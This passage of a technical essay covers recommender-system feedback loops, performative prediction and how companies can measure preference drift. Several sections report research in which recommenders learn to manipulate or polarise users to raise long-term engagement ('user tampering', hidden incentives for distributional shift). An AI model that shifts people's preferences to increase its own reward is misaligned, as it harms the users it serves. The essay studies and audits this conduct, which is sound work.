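Much of this result is already assumed in the premise, because the formula makes the user's taste for every item, including items she has never seen, slightly more extreme than the system currently predicts. If c is zero, the expected update is zero and nothing is amplified. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary matrix factorisation would not stop this kind of drift in users, but it is not evidence that users drift this way. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) makes the narrower objection that the analysis covers only matrix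 factorisation and leaves out causality.

In a simulation in the same paper, Kalimeris and colleagues made between 0.1% and 1% of items "problematic" and gave the users an initial leaning towards them. However rare these items were, the system became more and more likely to recommend them, and ordinary items with similar features served as a bridge to them. A low overall rate of harmful content can therefore hide a high rate for the people most drawn to it, so the record should break the rate down by user.

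The paper also reports a live experiment at Facebook on people for whom borderline nudity had made up more than 25% of the videos they saw over a week. Engineers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these people and changed nothing for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%, so demotion evidently does not have to reduce engagement. But the experiment did not measure what people wanted before or after, so it does not test whether their tastes had been drifting.

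### Exploration as a remedy

In the two-topic feed, exploration works reliably because the click rates are fixed and the reserve guarantees cooking a place, but it is less reliable if tastes grow with exposure. Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the scores of the recommender that had full information about the user's interests. A small amount of noise made her interests degenerate faster, because it led the system to the items whose appeal grew quickest. Larger amounts slowed the process again. Even purely random recommendations eventually moved her interests to extremes, though much more slowly.

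A growing stock of items helped more. Jiang and colleagues started with 100 items and added new ones at different rates. The random recommender and one that always tried unseen items first both stopped degenerating, even when the additions slowed over time. Thompson sampling, which picks items according to the chance that they are the best, stopped degenerating only when the stock grew at a constant rate. The recommenders with perfect knowledge degenerated regardless of the growth rate.

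The new clips that video apps constantly receive don't necessarily enlarge the stock of items, because an "item" in this model can also be a whole category. If exposure strengthens a user's interest in boxing as such, a thousand new boxing clips don't add an item to the stock.

Other remedies change how the system is trained. Kalimeris and colleagues found in simulation that smaller updates to the system's estimate of a user weakened the amplification, but they considered this infeasible in Facebook's production system. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the training data to offset the influence of earlier recommendations. This raised utility and made users less alike.

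An entry that reads "10% exploration" is too vague for predicting any of this. It could mean a reserved part of the feed, noise added to every score, or priority for new uploads. The entry should state which of these the system uses, how it draws the items, and which users it leaves out.

### When retraining settles down

Performative prediction, which came up earlier as the study of predictions that alter their own population, offers a general condition for a loop to settle. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the data that result when a company deploys a model with parameters θ. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

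new θ = the parameters with the lowest average error on D(old θ)

A model is performatively stable if refitting it on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same formula works for clicks. Suppose a user would click on boxing clips with probability 0.5 + 0.2 and on cooking clips with probability 0.5 − 0.2 if the platform's predictions had no effect on her. The platform predicts 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ, and this shifts her actual click probabilities by 0.2θ in the same direction, perhaps because the platform gives better slots to clips it confidently expects her to click. Retraining takes θ from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and on towards 0.25. At 0.25, the platform correctly predicts that she will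 click on 75% of boxing clips.

The optimal θ is 0.33. At that value the platform overestimates clicks on boxing, predicting 83% when the true figure is 77%. Its average squared error is still lower than at θ = 0.25, because a person who clicks 77% of the time is easier to predict than one who clicks 75% of the time. Ordinary retraining stops at 0.25 and does not optimize for this reduction in error.

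The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the formal condition for retraining to reach a single stable point:

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. γ measures how sharply the error must rise as the model moves away from the best fit (strong convexity), and is unrelated to the discount factor. β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change when the data or the parameters change (smoothness). Roughly, people must react weakly to the model compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never converge.

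This condition would be hard to check for a live feed, because estimating ε requires knowing how users would react to models the company has not deployed. Kalimeris and colleagues add that many real recommenders, including those that use matrix factorisation, don't meet the framework's requirements. The framework also assumes that D is fixed, so redeploying January's model in December would bring back January's behaviour, which is implausible given how much users and creators remember.

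A recommender can stabilize at a bad result. Without exploration, the two-topic feed settles at 100% boxing. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges on the model with the highest error when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. If a company reports that its recommendations have stopped changing, a reviewer still needs to ask what the system now recommends.

Later work relaxes the condition on ε. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo showed that, however the population reacts, learning rules called no-regret algorithms produce a sequence of models that is approximately stable as a mixture, meaning a random choice among the successive versions. This is weaker than the stability of a single settled model, since users would still meet different versions.

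### Creators who respond to the ranker

All of the simulations above leave creators out. Chaney and colleagues only remark that changes in consumption may alter what gets made, and that Amazon and Netflix produce content based on their customers' behaviour. Performative prediction can include creators, because Perdomo and colleagues show that it covers strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better decision from a model.

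The celebrity thumbnails from earlier give a simple example. Let w be the weight that the ranker puts on a celebrity's face, scaled so that the first fit, before any creator reacts, gives w = 1. If creators respond in proportion to w, the next refit gives

new w = 1 − k·w

where k is the strength of the creators' response. The numbers that follow are invented, but they show how much depends on k.

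With k at 0.5, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.63, and settles at 0.67. The ranker is then stable, but celebrities remain permanently more common in thumbnails than they were before the ranker gave them weight. Someone who tracked only the weight would miss this change. With k at 1, the weight alternates between 1 and 0 forever. With k at 1.2, the swings widen, from 1 to −0.2 to 1.24 to −0.49. The requirement that k be less than 1 corresponds to the condition ε < γ/β.

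Retraining on older data as well as new can stabilize the loop. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier deployments. In the thumbnail example with k at 1.2, suppose each refit uses equal amounts of data from the last two rounds. The weight then goes from 1 to 0.4, 0.16, 0.66 and 0.51, and settles at about 0.45. The length of the training window is worth recording because it can determine whether a feed oscillates.

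Real creators respond more slowly and less uniformly than those in the example. Some copy a trick a year late, and some give up and leave the platform. The example is useful mainly as a reminder to track the supply of content separately from the ranker.

### Two simulations with opposite headlines

Two recent simulations, largely by the same team, appear to contradict each other. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that the loop makes individual shoppers' purchases more varied. The February 2026 paper by Barlacchi and colleagues, introduced earlier, reported that they become less varied.

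The two simulations work in much the same way. Both start from real Amazon purchase histories, and the 2026 paper adds listening histories from the music service Last.fm. For each simulated purchase, the shopper follows a recommendation with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses for herself. The platform refits its recommender every month for two simulated years.

Both papers measure variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a shopper bought each of her items equally often and approaches 1 if a few items dominate. The 2025 paper compares populations with different adoption rates at the end of the two years. As adoption rose from none to full, variety increased, with the average individual Gini falling by 11% to 35% depending on the recommender. The same comparison in the 2026 paper mostly shows the same effect, although it is mild on the Amazon data. The decline in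 variety that the 2026 paper reports comes from following each population month by month with η held constant.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose the Gini starts at 0.4 without recommendations and at 0.3 with full adoption, and each rises by 0.1 over the two years. Both populations become less varied, but the one that follows recommendations is still the more varied of the two at the end.

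The decline over time is weak evidence against recommenders, however. Barlacchi and colleagues describe the trend as similar at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so something other than the recommender probably produces most of it. One candidate is the rule for the shoppers' own choices, which takes 40% of the options from the items the shopper has bought most and another 40% from the most popular items overall. This rule would reinforce habits even if the platform recommended nothing.

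The measure may also contribute to the erosion, because the paper defines the Gini over a shopper's entire purchase history. A shopper who buys the same two staples every month, plus one thing she has never bought before, has a Gini of 0 after one month and 0.52 after a year, although her habits haven't changed. If the monthly figures use running totals, as the definition suggests, some of the erosion comes from the growing purchase history rather than from changes in behavior.

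The collective results are more convincing, because they do vary with adoption. In the 2026 simulation of Amazon shoppers, the recommender SpectralCF raised the Gini coefficient of total sales from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, which means most purchases were of a few products. Under three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between shoppers' baskets more than doubled. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by 15% at most. The choice of algorithm also matters. In the 2025 simulation, full adoption of LightGCN raised the overlap by 110%, while full adoption of NeuMF lowered it by a third.

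### How much weight a simulation can bear

The main objection to this work is that the results depend on rules of user behaviour that nobody has checked against real users. The modellers acknowledge much of this. Jiang and colleagues note that users' interests are hidden, so any study of real degeneration would need a reliable proxy for them. The 2025 paper by Barlacchi and colleagues lists price sensitivity, brand loyalty and the search for novelty among the traits its simulated shoppers lack. It calls for validation against long-run data and leaves the frequency of retraining for future work. The 2026 paper cites a study by Zeng and colleagues in which changing the rule for how users choose significantly altered the predicted diversity.

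Defenders of simulation can reply that the alternatives are poor. Platforms restrict outside experiments, these experiments tend to be short, and no field study can observe the same people over the same two years both with and without retraining. Chaney and colleagues argue that comparing each recommender with a random one and an ideal one limits the influence of their assumptions about users, and report that their results held under other assumptions about the effect of rank. The 2025 paper cites a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on a retail site, in which collaborative filtering also increased individual variety and reduced collective variety.

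These replies have some merit, but less than they seem to. Comparing recommenders removes an error only if the error affects them all equally, and users who get bored of hits would hurt a popularity ranking more than the others. The retail experiment supports the comparison between more and less use of recommendations, but it is not evidence about how variety changes over two years. Re-running a simulation is even weaker support. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a simulation tool, implements the set-up of Chaney and colleagues in both its single-training and repeated-training forms. This is a useful check on the code, but a faithful copy has the same simulated users as the original.

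A documenter can still safely take a mechanism and a direction from a model, provided the record states the conditions. The size of the effect and its timing have to come from measurements of the system itself. For the two-topic feed, an entry might read:

- Mechanism: the platform allocates the feed by click totals, without correcting for exposure.
- Assumption: clicks per impression stay at 10% for boxing and 8% for cooking.
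- Prediction: boxing gains share at each retraining and levels off near 80%, because exploration splits 10% of the feed evenly.
- Evidence against: boxing passes 85%, or either click rate moves by more than one percentage point.

The last line is the most useful because the team can use it to decide what to look for. If boxing's share passes 85% while the click rates hold steady, the team has probably misdescribed its update rule or its exploration. If the click rate for boxing rises as people see more of it, the fixed-taste model is wrong and amplification becomes a serious possibility. If the rate falls, users may be getting bored. Either change could also come from new users joining or from better boxing clips, and the team can't use the model to distinguish these causes.

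## Testing whether the system gains by changing its users

In the loops of the previous section, any change in users' preferences was a by-product. A recommender with a longer planning horizon can have an incentive to cause such a change, because its reward function also counts the clicks users make afterward. For example, if people click on boxing more often after seeing a lot of it, the system can gain by showing boxing early.

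### When a longer horizon pays

Suppose a user clicks on neutral items with probability 0.5 and on divisive items with probability 0.4. Once she has seen three divisive items, she clicks on further ones with probability 0.7. Over four items, a neutral feed gets 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 expected clicks, and a divisive feed gets 3 × 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.9. Over five items, the neutral feed gets 2.5 and the divisive feed gets 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.6. A system that maximizes expected clicks therefore gains by changing her if it plans five items ahead, but not if it plans only four ahead.

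The first three divisive items lose 0.3 clicks in total, and each later one gains 0.2. Discounting delays the point at which the divisive feed moves ahead. With a discount factor of 0.8, it moves ahead at the sixth item instead of the fifth. With a discount factor below about 0.69, it never does. Kuaishou's retention system uses a discount factor of 0.95 per visit. Its steps and rewards differ from this example's, so the comparison shows only that its discount factor doesn't rule out such an incentive.

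Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that reinforcement learning recommenders generally score each click by the user's preferences at that moment. A click therefore counts as much after the user's preferences have changed as it did before. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing them to him scores −100 the first time and +100 each time after that, so the total score becomes positive at the third step.

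They also prove a general result for a simplified case with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough. The user above meets this condition because she clicks 70% of the time after the change and at most 50% of the time before it.

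A longer horizon can also remove an incentive. Clickbait raises clicks today but erodes trust, so a system that counts only the next click will recommend it, while one that also counts the later losses may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The length of the horizon therefore isn't enough to determine whether the system gains by changing its users. That also depends on how much the change reduces the reward and how soon the reduction appears.

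### Incentives that a short horizon hides

A company could try to avoid the problem by keeping the horizon at one step. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that this is harder than it sounds. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a recommender could change existing users' interests or cause some kinds of user to leave, and either could make clicks easier to predict. An incentive is "hidden" if the algorithm does not act on it, and a one-step horizon is supposed to hide the incentive to cause such shifts.

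Krueger and colleagues built two small tasks, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods keep the incentive hidden. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Predicting zero for both gives the smallest expected error in the current round, but predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other in the next round. A model fails the test if it makes that higher prediction, which increases its error now and reduces it later.

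The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the algorithm plays against its own previous move. Defecting gives 0.5 more reward in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An algorithm with a discount factor of zero values only the current round, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation represents giving up immediate reward to change the environment, for example by changing a user, in order to get more reward later.

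Simple gradient-based training passed both tests. The team then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often failed, even though the reward function and discount factor were unchanged. One likely reason is that this outer loop compares rewards over a longer period than the individual models do, so it favours copies that happened to invest.

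One algorithm, Q-learning, failed the test without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience. In three of five runs with a discount factor of zero, which makes the algorithm ignore future rewards, it still cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly compared the reward for cooperating after cooperation (0) with the reward for defecting after defection (−0.5). It therefore overestimated the value of cooperating.

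A company's live tests of rival variants could act as an outer loop in the same way. In the example above, a test would favour the neutral feed if it ended after four items and the divisive feed if it ended after five, even if both variants predicted only the next click. Krueger and colleagues didn't study such tests, so this is only an analogy, but it is a good reason to record how long each experiment ran and whether users stayed in the same variant throughout.

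The same paper simulates a news recommender. Users become more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top, and visit more or less often depending on how much they like it. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%. The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it shows only that the training method increased the change.

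To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the models through copies of the environment, so that no model benefits from its own investment. This "context swapping" reduced failures on the unit tests to near the baseline in most settings, but it did not work well for the news recommender. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes an objective for the same news setting that removes the system's incentive to change users' preferences, while still letting it respond when preferences change for other reasons. In the paper's experiment, removing this incentive did not guarantee safety in an unstable environment.

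### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use "user tampering" to mean a recommender manipulating a user's opinions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement. They call tampering *learnable* if the system can affect the user's hidden interests and would raise its expected reward by doing so. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended if trained the same way in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

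Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a system that recommends 30 political articles to one of five users. The "strong left" user initially clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4, and on centrist and right-wing articles with probability 0.1. Each right-wing article the system offers her tends to raise her probability of clicking on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 0.75. This rule comes from research in which exposure to opposing views could increase polarisation.

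Recommending a right-wing article to this user instead of a left-wing one loses the system 0.3 expected clicks. If seeing the right-wing article raises her probability of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.40 to 0.44 (an invented figure), the system recovers the loss after eight left-wing articles, so it gets more clicks overall by polarising her early.

The system learned to do this with a discount factor of 0.999. It used about the first quarter of the session to identify which side the user was on. For a left-wing user, it then recommended mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mainly left-wing articles in the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It didn't follow this pattern for the centrist, whose preferences it couldn't change in the simulation. The same pattern appeared with four users who were not in the training population.

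A cruder policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that some policies earned similar rewards without exploiting tampering. But about a third of the random recommendations came from the opposing side, so the cruder policy polarised users too, as Kasirzadeh and Evans partly acknowledge. The comparison doesn't show what a policy that polarised nobody would have earned.

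The researchers chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The deep learning versions that suit large platforms might not find the same strategy. Checking a live service for exploitation is also hard, because the definition requires a second system trained on users whom recommendations can't affect. An engineering team could approximate this in a simulator by freezing the users' tastes, retraining the system and seeing which recommendations change.

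### Estimating the shift before launch

Before deploying a recommender, a company would ideally know whether it will shift users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on logs of what users saw and chose. The model infers preferences that would explain those choices and predicts how they would change under a recommender not yet deployed.

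To judge the predicted change, they compare it with "safe shifts", meaning changes they are willing to trust. One baseline is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if a recommender picked items at random, which they call the natural preference shift. They then value the items users chose by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences the users would have had under the random recommender. A recommender that scores well only on the first measure may be succeeding by changing its users.

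The table gives average total scores over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender earned 31% more engagement than the one-step recommender, but with items that were worthless by the users' initial preferences. The penalised version was also rewarded in training for items that score well on the two baselines, which largely solved the problem. It lost 30% of the engagement, a loss the paper calls slight, and ended up below the one-step system. Few companies that depend on engagement would accept this loss voluntarily.

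These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which no company has. With preferences estimated from the logs, the unpenalised long-horizon system got a combined score of 8.91 instead of its true 6.33, but the penalised system still ranked higher. A company could use such estimates to choose between two candidate systems, but the size of the predicted shift is less reliable.

In the simulation, users with certain preferences behave more predictably, so a long-horizon system can gain by shifting people toward those preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that not every real setting will have this property. The method also requires an assumption about how people choose among the items they see. On a live platform, the random baseline has a further weakness: even a random sample of videos is partly a product of the system, because creators have shaped the stock of videos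 to suit the current ranker.

### Users who push back

The users in these simulations never notice that they are changing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who do notice and respond by clicking less, so the users, not the platform, apply the model's policies for managing opinion drift.

An opinion is a number from −1 to 1. After a click it becomes

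new opinion = α · original opinion + β · neighbours' average opinion + (1 − α − β) · recommendation

If the user doesn't click, the recommendation drops out and the other two weights scale up to add to 1. A passive user clicks with a fixed probability. A reactive user cuts her click probability by a fixed factor whenever her opinion is too far from where it started.

For example, a user with no social contacts starts with an opinion of −1, and the platform always recommends content at 1. Her own last opinion replaces the neighbours' average, α is 0.4 and β is 0.1. If she keeps clicking 90% of the time, her expected opinion settles near 0, about halfway to the recommendation. If she is reactive, her click probability falls towards zero and her opinion returns to −1. If she had neighbours who kept clicking, some of the platform's influence would still reach her through them.

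Reacting is worthwhile only for users who care enough about keeping their opinions, because it means giving up content they enjoy. The click probability in this model can only fall, so a reactive user who keeps drifting eventually stops using the recommendations. The modeled platform is also simple, either recommending the same thing forever or repeating whatever has attracted the most clicks, with occasional exploration. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which people adapt their consumption to recommendations, but their own results are proofs and simulations.

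Reactions like these can make a preference shift unprofitable. Suppose the user in the first example halves her clicking after five divisive items. Over six items, the divisive feed then earns 2.95 clicks and the neutral feed earns 3.0. A system that plans six items ahead no longer gains by showing her divisive items throughout. (If the session always ended after six items, it could still gain by showing one neutral item first and then five divisive ones, for 3.1.)

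### Evidence from deployed systems

No published study appears to have shown that a deployed recommender learned to shift its users' preferences because doing so raised its reward. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that their simulation contributed less to understanding how tampering would appear in a real setting. In live tests at YouTube and Kuaishou, people watched more or returned more often, but this could be because the system matched content to them better, because it changed them, or both.

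*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) comes closer with a randomised experiment on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

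Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender discovering preferences that users already had. In their account, it had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign produced the missing clicks, and later updates gave related content more weight. They support this with data on which categories gained exposure and on differences between users who had previously seen more of such content and those who had seen less.

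This is good evidence that a week of altered exposure can change a live recommender for much longer. It is weaker evidence about whether the users changed, because someone who came to like celebrity videos during the campaign would also have clicked on more of them and received more afterwards. Even if users did change, the experiment doesn't show an algorithm finding a profitable way to change them, because people at the company chose the campaign and meant it to reduce late-night use.

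Repeated retraining with a short horizon can have the same effect as planning. Suppose the system in the first example predicts only the next click. It starts by showing neutral items, because users click on them with probability 0.5, compared with 0.4 for divisive items. If one item in ten is a divisive item shown as exploration, then after 30 items about 59% of users have seen at least three and now click on divisive items with probability 0.7. If the model uses viewing history as an input, it can learn this at the next retraining. It will then fill those users' feeds with divisive items, because 0.7 is higher than the 0.5 for neutral items.

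Those users end up with the feed a long-horizon system would have chosen, even though the model's objective did not include future clicks. Shortening the horizon would not prevent this. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the one-step recommender moved users towards the same preferences as the long-horizon one, but less strongly. In a real log, an analyst would also have to rule out the loops in which feeds change while users' tastes stay fixed.

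### Which changes are illegitimate

If the divisive items in the first example were jazz, all the numbers would be the same. A listener clicks on jazz less than on pop at first, hears three pieces, and then prefers it. Most people would say that the system that plans five items ahead served her well by introducing her to music she likes. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues likewise say of Bob's case that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. We therefore can't tell from the reward figures alone which preference shifts are wrong.

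Krueger and colleagues focus on the system's incentives. They would often prefer a system with no incentive to change users' preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them, because good arguments and evidence also change people's minds. Focusing on incentives avoids having to decide which preferences are better. But it would not catch the accidental shift caused by short-horizon retraining, and it fits badly with a language tutor or a therapy app, which is meant to change the user.

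*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. It accepts preference change as natural but objects to large or rapid shifts driven by the system, especially if they leave the person worse off. Such limits are easier to monitor than incentives. However, a limit on size alone does not distinguish a new love of jazz from a new belief in conspiracies. The paper also acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and stage of life.

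The user could also judge, but her verdict may depend on when she gives it. The 2024 paper describes Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. If the assistant follows only her original wishes, it can never act on a change of mind. But if it is judged only by her final wishes, it can succeed by persuading her to care less about her health.

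Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of their own proposals allows a system to influence a person only if, under every set of preferences she could come to hold, she would prefer the outcome to having no system. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of this kind.

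Freezing the original preferences seems the weakest of these options for a service that people use for years. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that freezing them would serve a user badly if she developed an interest in politics on her own. The utility function in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model has a similar problem, because it counts any distance from the original opinion as a loss, even if the user has learned something. To keep a useful record, a company has to state which baseline it uses and which departures from it will lead to an investigation, but it doesn't have to resolve the dispute.

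### Questions for the engineers

A documenter should ask for written answers to these questions, with dates and system versions:

- How long after a recommendation can a click or return visit still affect the value that training assigns to it? The answer should be in both items and days.
- How long do experiments run, do users stay in the same variant, and which figures decide the winner? A three-month test can favour a preference shift even if every model in it predicts only the next click.
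- Does the model use a record of what it has already shown the user? If so, it can learn that exposure to a topic raises later clicks.
- Which topics lose exposure if the team sets the discount factor to zero and retrains on the same data? Those topics deserve a closer look, although some may simply be things that people learn to enjoy.
- Has the team trained the system in a simulator with fixed tastes and compared its recommendations with those of the normal version? What did the simulator assume about how users choose?
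- What evidence does the team have that users changed, as opposed to the system learning what they already liked?
- Which baseline does the team use to judge changes in users, and who chose it?
- If users come to regret a change and click less or leave, how long does it take for that loss to reach the reward function?
- Which preference shifts would the team accept, and which would make it stop or reverse a launch? The team should answer this before it sees the results.

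## Measuring drift from inside the company

An engineering team can answer few of these questions unless somebody started collecting the data years earlier. Outsiders can observe what a feed shows people, but only the operator can rerun an old model or keep a random group of users on it while everyone else gets newer ones.

### Keeping the metrics fixed

Suppose a video service tracks, as one of its oversight metrics, the share of its recommendations that are distressing, such as footage of real injuries. It recorded 4.0% in 2024 and 7.0% in 2026. Before looking for a cause, the team has to check that it counted the same thing in both years.

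A large service needs a classifier to label its videos. Suppose the 2024 classifier caught 60% of distressing videos, its replacement catches 90%, and neither raises false alarms. If 6.7% of recommended videos were distressing throughout, the measured share would still rise from 4.0% to 6.0% at the switch. To avoid this, the team can store a random sample of recommendations every month and run each new classifier on the old samples too. Human raters should also label part of each sample, using the same written guidelines every time, because a classifier can get worse as the videos change.

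The team also has to define what counts as showing someone an item. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) counted a tweet as encountered once at least half of it had stayed on screen for half a second. A shorter threshold would have included more tweets that people only scrolled past.

The titles in some categories have to change as the catalogue changes. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether changes to Netflix's recommender favoured popular titles. Titles come and go, so popularity before the experiment was a poor guide to popularity during it. The researchers therefore used a fixed rule instead of a fixed list, defining "superstars" as the top 5% of titles by plays during the experiment and the "long tail" as the bottom half. Because the recommender itself influences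 plays, they repeated the analysis with titles ranked only by the control group's plays, and found the same pattern. A company that uses this method should archive both the rule and the list of titles it produces in each period.

### Archiving and replaying models

If the imaginary service has checked all this and the rise to 7.0% is real, it can next work out how much of the rise came from the model. That requires a working copy of the 2024 system.

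Besides the ranking model's parameters, that copy needs to include the candidate generator, the weights, the re-ranking rules, the exploration settings and the code that turns a viewing history into model inputs. To test the new model under old conditions, the team also needs a sample of users' histories and the catalogue as they stood in 2024. It is best to test the archive on the day the team makes it, by checking that it reproduces that day's logged recommendations. Because people later delete videos and accounts, the team should also note how much of the old sample has survived.

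In a replay, the team gives an archived model a set of users and videos and records what it would recommend, without showing the results to anyone. The imaginary service gets these shares of distressing content:

| | 2024 users and content | 2026 users and content |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 2026 model | 5.0% | 7.0% |

There are two ways to get from 4.0% to 7.0%. If the team changes the users and content first, the rate goes up 1.5 points to 5.5%, and the new model then adds another 1.5. If it changes the model first, the rate goes up 1.0 point to 5.0%, and the new users and content add 2.0. Averaging the two orders gives

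model: (1.5 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.25 points

surroundings: (1.5 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.75 points

The orders give different results because the two changes reinforce each other. Separately they would add 1.0 and 1.5 points, but together they add 3.0. Perhaps the new model gives more weight to viewing time, and the 2026 catalogue has more distressing videos that people watch to the end. The average splits the extra half point equally by convention, which doesn't show how much of it each change caused, so the team should keep all four rates. The same method, known in game theory as the Shapley value, works with more factors, but separating users from content would already require eight rates and six orders.

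If each rate is based on 10,000 independent recommendations, the model's 1.25 points have a 95% margin of sampling error of about 0.44 points. The real margin is wider because recommendations to the same user resemble each other.

The 2024 model may also have no information about videos uploaded since it was trained, because many models learn a separate set of numbers for each video in their training data. The team can refit the 2024 code on 2026 data, but this tests the old design rather than the old model. Running both the original and the refitted model is worthwhile where possible, because the difference between them gives a rough estimate of how much retraining alone contributed to the drift.

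### What replay leaves out

The 1.75 points include the service's own effect on users and creators, so they don't isolate the outside world's contribution. The users of 2026 have spent two years watching what the service's newer models chose for them, which has shaped their histories, and creators have spent that time learning what those models promote. Replaying the old model on today's users estimates what would happen if the service switched back now, but not what those users would have watched, or come to like, if it had never switched.

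To measure the newer models' total effect on their users, the service needs a holdout. Suppose it had kept a random 1% of users on the 2024 model, and 4.6% of their recommendations in 2026 are distressing. When the team replays the 2024 model on everyone else's histories, using the same catalogue, the rate is 5.5%. The 0.9-point difference comes from how two years of newer models changed those histories. The current model's rate for everyone else is 7.0%, so the newer models' total effect is 7.0 − 4.6 = 2.4 points, while replay on current users gives only 7.0 − 5.5 = 1.5. Some of the 0.9 points may be preference shift and some may only reflect different exposure, and the holdout alone can't separate them.

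A company can't reliably create such a group afterwards by moving people back. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) discusses a field experiment on X in which switching people from the chronological feed to the ranking algorithm had an effect, but switching others in the opposite direction showed none. If exposure to the algorithm has lasting effects, people who have already used it are a poor substitute for people who never have.

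The holdout also has to be big enough. With n users in each group, a test will detect a difference of the following size about 80% of the time:

2.8 · s · √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation between users. If s is 10 percentage points, two groups of 100,000 are enough to detect a difference of 0.13 points in distressing content. But if the team is worried about a particular kind of user, and each group contains only 1,000 of them, the difference would have to be 1.25 points. This is a serious limit, since harmful content may reach mainly a small group.

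### Learned ad blindness at Google

Google developed a way to measure the effect of past exposure in live traffic. Its engineers wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads ("ads blindness"), and whether good ads have the opposite effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why an ordinary long test didn't work. If group A sees the usual ads and group B sees more of them, the difference in clicks combines the immediate effect of the extra ads with the effect of anything group B has learned. The immediate effect is usually much larger, and it changes with the season and other updates.

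Their solution was to end the test by showing both groups the same ads. Any difference that remains in this "post-period" must come from what the groups saw earlier. The drawback is that they can't measure this effect until the treatment ends, often after several months.

They therefore added another group that sees the B ads for only one day. Its members are chosen again each day from people who otherwise see the usual ads. On any day, the long-term and one-day B groups see the same kind of ads but have different histories, so the engineers can track the learning as it happens. The replay comparison above, 5.5% against 4.6%, follows the same logic.

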